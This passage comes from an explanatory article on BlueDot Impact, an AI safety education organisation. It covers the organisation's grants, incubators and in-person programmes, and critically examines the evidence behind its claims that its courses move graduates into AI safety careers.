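| Career transition | 84 | $5.3 million | About $63,000 |
| Media | 11 | $803,000 | About $73,000 |
| Seed, for new projects and organisations | 19 | $1.5 million | About $79,000 |

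These add up to about $11.9 million, while BlueDot's *About us* page gives $12.6 million. The difference may come from grants outside the four schemes, or BlueDot may have updated the pages at different times. People can apply without having taken a course, so not all the money went to graduates, and BlueDot does not publish how much of it did.

The rapid grants scheme has grown from 77 grants to well over a thousand in about seven months. Small grants are a cheap way to find out who will do good work, and a few failures matter little at $3,200 each. But a small team has to make many decisions quickly, and BlueDot does not seem to have published an evaluation of what the grants achieved.

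The career grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, support people who leave their jobs to work on AI safety or biosecurity. In *The Bridge*, an early description of the scheme, BlueDot argued that the field's biggest bottleneck was getting the right people to commit fully, rather than a lack of ideas or funding. Grants can help with this because, even in a well-funded field, an experienced engineer may not be able to afford six months without a salary.

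BlueDot also started looking for founders. It launched AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund, and within two months the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures, according to BlueDot Impact. BlueDot invited a handful of them to "incubator weeks", where they worked on their ideas in person. The first $130,000 in grants went to a tool for assessing risk in AI insurance and to cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

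This worked best for founders who arrived with both expertise and an idea. As a second experiment, BlueDot picked the problem first, stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics, and then tried to recruit experienced entrepreneurs to solve it. It argued that a lockdown would collapse if people in food, water and energy supply were too afraid of infection to go to work, and that reusable respirators could protect them. BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time. It later drafted similar plans for disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting pandemics early, and it uses them to decide where to send people, as it explained in *A playbook for field strategy*.

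The incubator weeks have continued. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed one in London with a deadline of 26 May 2026. BlueDot now holds them in San Francisco, where participants spend five days testing whether they would make good co-founders and can receive up to $200,000.

Other in-person programmes are newer. From 31 August to 3 September 2026, 24 people attended BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, a residential experiment in Berkeley. They read original sources, debated assigned positions and wrote memos about their career options. The Deep Field Fellowship will run for eight weeks in San Francisco from 1 February 2027. BlueDot will pay for flights, housing and food, according to BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, which also lists an AI security bootcamp.

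### The case for the changes, and the objections

Erwan set out BlueDot's current strategy on 12 September 2026 in a post on its blog, *What we're building at BlueDot*, subtitled "The most important problems still need owners". BlueDot now advises people entering the field to start from a problem they want to solve instead of from the jobs that are open. This fits the decision to fund founders, who start new organisations instead of applying for advertised jobs.

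BlueDot also asked more than ten AI safety organisations about their hiring needs. According to post titles listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), the organisations most wanted people who could "hit the ground running". That is a good reason to offer projects, career grants and an eight-week fellowship, but a weaker reason to offer a five-day first course with no project, unless people go on to do something longer.

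There is little published criticism of the redesign, and graduates' posts mostly describe what they learned. In *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (Into AI Safety, 2025), Ang, BlueDot's first hire, discussed elitism, exclusion and echo chambers as common problems in AI safety, and how BlueDot tries to reduce them. The host, Jacob Haimes, had worked for BlueDot as a facilitator, so this was more a friendly conversation than an outside review.

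The worry about exclusion applies to admissions. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of those to Frontier AI Governance. It said most of the rejected governance applicants had chosen the wrong course. Some wanted help complying with AI regulations at work, and others were interested in algorithmic bias and fairness, which neither course covers.

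BlueDot says it does not select mainly on CVs and has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. It looks for people who are already taking action, for instance by writing, building things or going to events. Taking action is probably a better sign of commitment than a famous university, but selecting for it still favours people with free time and an AI safety community nearby. People without either may have the most to gain from a course.

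BlueDot now teaches people which problems matter, picks some of those problems itself and funds people to work on them, which makes echo chambers harder to avoid. Its AGI Strategy course does include sessions on objections and alternative strategies.

### Local versions

People BlueDot rejects can still study the public materials with a local group. Groups do not need permission, but they must credit BlueDot and make clear that they are running the course themselves. For example, a student society can advertise a course "based on" AGI Strategy but cannot issue certificates for completing BlueDot's version. BlueDot may pay for a venue, snacks or a stipend if a group seems especially promising.

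Some groups run much shorter versions of the courses. Students at Northwestern University drew most of the material for their *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* from BlueDot, still under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. They asked for only an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week for six weeks. In Buenos Aires, the group BAISH adopted the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. By April 2026, BlueDot had given its organiser, Eitán Sprejer, $4,200 to pay the facilitators.

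## What surveys and career tracking show about impact

BlueDot teaches people so that they will work on AI safety or biosecurity. Its success therefore depends on the courses' counterfactual effect, the difference between what graduates did and what they would have done without the course. Nobody has published a direct measurement of this. EA Cambridge asked participants about their career plans in 2021, and BlueDot later looked up what people from the 2022 alignment course were doing.

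### What participants said in 2021

After the summer 2021 course, EA Cambridge asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose from 57.5% to 68.0%. Participants rated their willingness to recommend the course at 8.51 out of 10 and their facilitators at 8.41. The exercises scored only 5.74, and many people skipped them because the facilitators never brought them up.

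Only 83 of the 168 participants replied, and people who enjoyed the course were probably more likely to fill in the form. If the other 85 did not change their plans, the average rise for the whole group was about 5 percentage points instead of 10.5. It was lower if the course put some of them off.

The organisers asked for both figures after the course because they thought applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. That was a sensible worry, but people who have just spent seven weeks on a subject may remember themselves as less committed than they were. Asking after offers went out but before the first session would have reduced both problems.

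The starting figure of 57.5% means the average respondent remembered already leaning towards an AI safety career before the course, which left less room for the course to change minds. One participant became more certain over the seven weeks that AI safety was the wrong career for them, which is useful to learn but lowers the average.

Thomas Woodside, who wrote the scheduling program for the 2021 course, got more survey replies when he managed Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer programme, by requiring students to complete the final survey before they received their last stipend payment. He reported that all 63 graduates completed it. The survey did not include the 41 students who had dropped out.

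### The career study of the 2022 course

BlueDot published its most detailed evidence of impact in *2022 AI Alignment Course* (June 2024). It had received 450 applications for the course and made 342 offers. BlueDot's staff reviewed the CVs, experience and career plans in the applications and judged that 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety.

About two years later, they searched for the same people on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, looking for work motivated by AI safety. They also surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were working roughly full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105.

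BlueDot gave the new share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. More seriously, 342 is the number of offers, and BlueDot acknowledged that in 2022 it had no reliable way of knowing who attended or did the reading. Someone who never turned up could therefore count as a graduate, and their later job as a success. No-shows could also have lowered the percentage, so it may be too high or too low.

BlueDot divided the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Of these, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had no career plans.

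For those 20, BlueDot compared their plans in January 2022 with what they had done since, and read their survey answers. It concluded that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course, though its summary makes this claim about all 20. For the other 85, BlueDot relied on survey answers that described finding good roles sooner and doing better in them, but it did not report how much sooner they found these roles.

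At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. The cost per person depends heavily on whom BlueDot can take credit for.

| People credited to the course | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| All 105 newcomers | About £1,430 |
| All 20 without earlier plans | About £7,500 |
| 11 of the 20, the smallest number that counts as "most" | About £13,700 |

Even the last figure is low compared with a year's salary for one researcher. Bringing the other 85 people into the field sooner could also be worth a lot. If the course helped each of them start three months earlier, it added about 21 years of work in total. But three months is only an illustration, and the true figure could be close to zero for people who were already applying for jobs.

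### How much the course caused

The 20 career changers are the best evidence in the study. Applicants had a reason to claim an interest in AI safety, so those who did not claim one probably had no firm plans. Some of the 85 may have exaggerated their interest, so BlueDot's grouping may miss a few people whose plans changed.

But everyone in the study had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, and some of the 20 had not thought about their careers yet. BlueDot also did not publish how many of the 342 started without plans to enter the field. Twenty would be a remarkable result if that group numbered 40, but might be expected of 200 curious people in a fast-growing field.

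The AI safety field grew fast. ChatGPT came out between BlueDot's two counts, and BlueDot wrote in 2024 that graduates now had far more opportunities, which it gave as a reason to expect more impact from its later courses. Those opportunities are also a reason to expect more of the 2022 applicants to have found jobs in AI safety with or without the course.

BlueDot's staff decided who counted as working on AI safety, knowing that everyone they looked up had been offered a place. They also had more information the second time, because they searched people's whole online presence and had survey answers, which may have revealed work they would have missed in an application. BlueDot did not publish its criteria or say how many alumni answered the survey.

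BlueDot could have used the 108 or so applicants who did not get an offer as a comparison group, which would help with most of these problems. After excluding applicants already in the field, someone who did not know who had received offers could have looked up all 450 in the same way. The course might account for nearly 90 of the 105 newcomers if 5% of the people without offers had also moved into AI safety, but only about 24 if 25% had.

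The comparison would still be imperfect. BlueDot presumably rejected the applicants who seemed less suitable, and they may have been less likely to enter the field anyway, which would make the course look more effective than it was. Some rejected applicants could have read the free curriculum or joined a later round, which would make the course look less effective. The groups are also small enough that chance could produce a gap of about ten percentage points. BlueDot's 20 people amount to a gap of less than six points, so the comparison could have tested whether the course created most of the 105 careers, but it could not have confirmed the more modest claim of 20.

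In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, proposed a better design, which would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Their application scores would be almost the same, so a large difference in their careers 18 months later would probably come from the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Researchers could find most of the outcomes on public profiles, though they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

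Thomas-Walters thought most programmes were too small to do this alone. BlueDot may be an exception, since it now has thousands of participants and rejects more than half of the applicants to its AGI Strategy course. If staff still make the final decision, as they did on the 2024 alignment course, the cut-off will be somewhat blurred, but researchers can account for that.

One commenter, who had worked with the training programme ML4Good, objected that a few outstanding participants produce most of a programme's value, and that a study of borderline applicants would miss them. Another commenter suggested something similar, and Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are the most likely to find jobs without help. This seems right for people who already know the field and have contacts in it. It is less convincing for an introductory course, where a very able lawyer or engineer might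 first take the subject seriously.

Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, was more pessimistic. In a 2024 remark that Thomas-Walters quoted, he said that people take a course because they are already interested, so its organisers will never know which later steps it caused. That is true of any one graduate, but with a few thousand applicants, a comparison group could still give a reasonable estimate of the average effect.

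### Later claims about jobs

BlueDot has since made several broader claims, with much less detail.

| Date | Claim | People trained, by BlueDot's count | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Around 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs" | About 5,000 | None |
| March 2026 | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | Over 6,000 | None |
| April 2026 | "Hundreds" at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute | Over 7,000 | None |
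| November 2026 | The same 25% | Over 10,000 | None |

The first claim comes from a plan for new courses that BlueDot Impact published in 2025, and it also appeared in a job advert. One in five is lower than the 36% from the 2022 course, even though "high-impact jobs" sounds like a broader category than full-time work on AI safety. Both figures could be right, because the total includes biosecurity and governance students, and newer graduates had had less time to find work. But BlueDot did not say which jobs counted, or whether it excluded people who already had one when they enrolled. Excluding them matters because the courses also attract people who already work in government and at AI companies.

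In the same advert, BlueDot Impact set a goal of placing 1,000 people in high-impact roles in 2025, about as many as it had counted over the previous three years. It does not seem to have published whether it met the goal.

BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months of a course. It had the same figure on its home page in March 2026, and its alumni total has grown by about 4,000 since then. The rate may have stayed the same, or BlueDot may not have recalculated it. If it applied to all 10,000 alumni, about 2,500 people would have found such roles. On the same page, BlueDot says that "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. BlueDot's alumni could make up a large part of the field, but it seems more likely that "impactful roles" covers more than AI safety jobs, or that "graduates" means a smaller group than alumni.

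The rate also depends on whether BlueDot counts graduates it cannot reach. If a programme has 1,000 graduates, hears from 400 and finds that 100 of those have suitable jobs, it could report 25% of the people it reached or 10% of all graduates. Generation, a job-training charity, used to leave out graduates it had lost touch with, which it described as standard practice. It has since changed its formula and now reports slightly lower figures, as it explained in *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit*. BlueDot has not said which approach it uses.

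Thomas-Walters criticised the 25% claim for giving no definition, denominator or method. She had audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants, so BlueDot is not unusual in lacking this evidence. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Her criticism of the 25% claim is fair, but BlueDot was more open about its 2022 course, for which it gave the number of people, the starting point and a short account of its method. It could give the same details for the newer figure without running a new study.

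ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, the full cost per outcome and the main caveats, but it had no comparison group either.

### Evidence from funders and other programmes

Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds BlueDot. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Bergal described a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on reducing global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list of options. Five people named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, compared with 82 mentions of university groups, 66 of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and 38 of effective altruism conferences.

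This is weak evidence against the course. The answers mostly concerned influences from 2020 to 2022, when the course was new and had reached only a few hundred people. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, received only six mentions, though it now has a strong reputation. Respondents may also have credited the university groups with some of the course's influence. Adam Kaufman, a researcher whose story Bergal included, first joined a reading group at Harvard that used the AI Safety Fundamentals name. A course can also help someone a lot without being one of the four biggest influences on their career.

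Bergal's team found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of training, and respondents may have thought of programmes the team funded because the team was asking. Both biases should have increased mentions of BlueDot's course, so five still looks low beside a claim that 105 people from a single round had entered the field. The two figures are compatible if the course mainly helped people who were already heading into the field.

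The size of BlueDot's grants suggests that its main funder is satisfied. Bergal listed BlueDot among her team's biggest grantees. But when Good Ventures listed the $25.6 million grant, it described BlueDot's mission and the purpose of the money without assessing results. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, told Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing its findings, and that he expected it had done the same for other large grantees. If so, the most thorough evaluation of BlueDot may be unpublished.

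The Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme provides rare evidence of how former AGI Safety Fundamentals participants did elsewhere. Of its 63 graduates, 29% (about 18 people) had completed that course or a similar reading group. Woodside found no significant link between this background and either grades or dropping out. This is weak evidence about the course's value either way, because the group was small, the category included other reading groups, and much of the programme consisted of machine-learning assignments, which AGI Safety Fundamentals did not teach people to do.

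Employers' views are more favourable. 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* surveyed leaders of groups working on AGI. Several said that, except in technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI to be hired. These are opinions rather than hiring records, but they come from people who make hiring decisions.

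### Whether the field needs more newcomers

Even if a course helps someone get a job they would not have got without it, the field may not gain a worker. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good.

There is some evidence that junior researchers are easy to replace. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The interviewees reported a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to hire still turned down promising candidates and looked for people who needed little supervision. Many interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

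Meanwhile, the supply of junior researchers is growing. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is at least as many as BlueDot thought were working full-time in the whole field in late 2025.

BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the employers it consulted also struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A 25-hour course can't turn a recent graduate into a senior researcher, but it might be enough for an experienced manager or civil servant who lacks only the background in AI, as the leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed also suggested.

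The shortage is also worse in some jobs than in others. BlueDot Impact argued in an event announcement, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants while other posts often attract only a few. It wanted more programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Founders are a particularly good answer to the objection because, if they can find experienced staff, they create posts instead of competing for them.

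Another reply is that a larger pool improves the best hires even when there are already plenty of applicants. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues this because top performers are far more productive than their colleagues. But employers have to recognise those people, and the managers MATS interviewed relied heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. An online course with thousands of alumni provides fewer opportunities for either than a three-month fellowship.

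The argument over timing is harder to settle. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who expected AI to match top experts by 2028 said they would already put less effort into early-stage recruitment, since newcomers might not become better than AI systems at research in time. Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, and that the objection applied mainly to programmes for schoolchildren. This makes the speed of career changes especially important for BlueDot, and the missing details behind its six-month figure would help show how quickly they happen.

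Employers could provide better evidence on whether graduates fill real gaps. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. A manager who would have left the post empty has gained more from the course than one who would have hired the runner-up with little regret.
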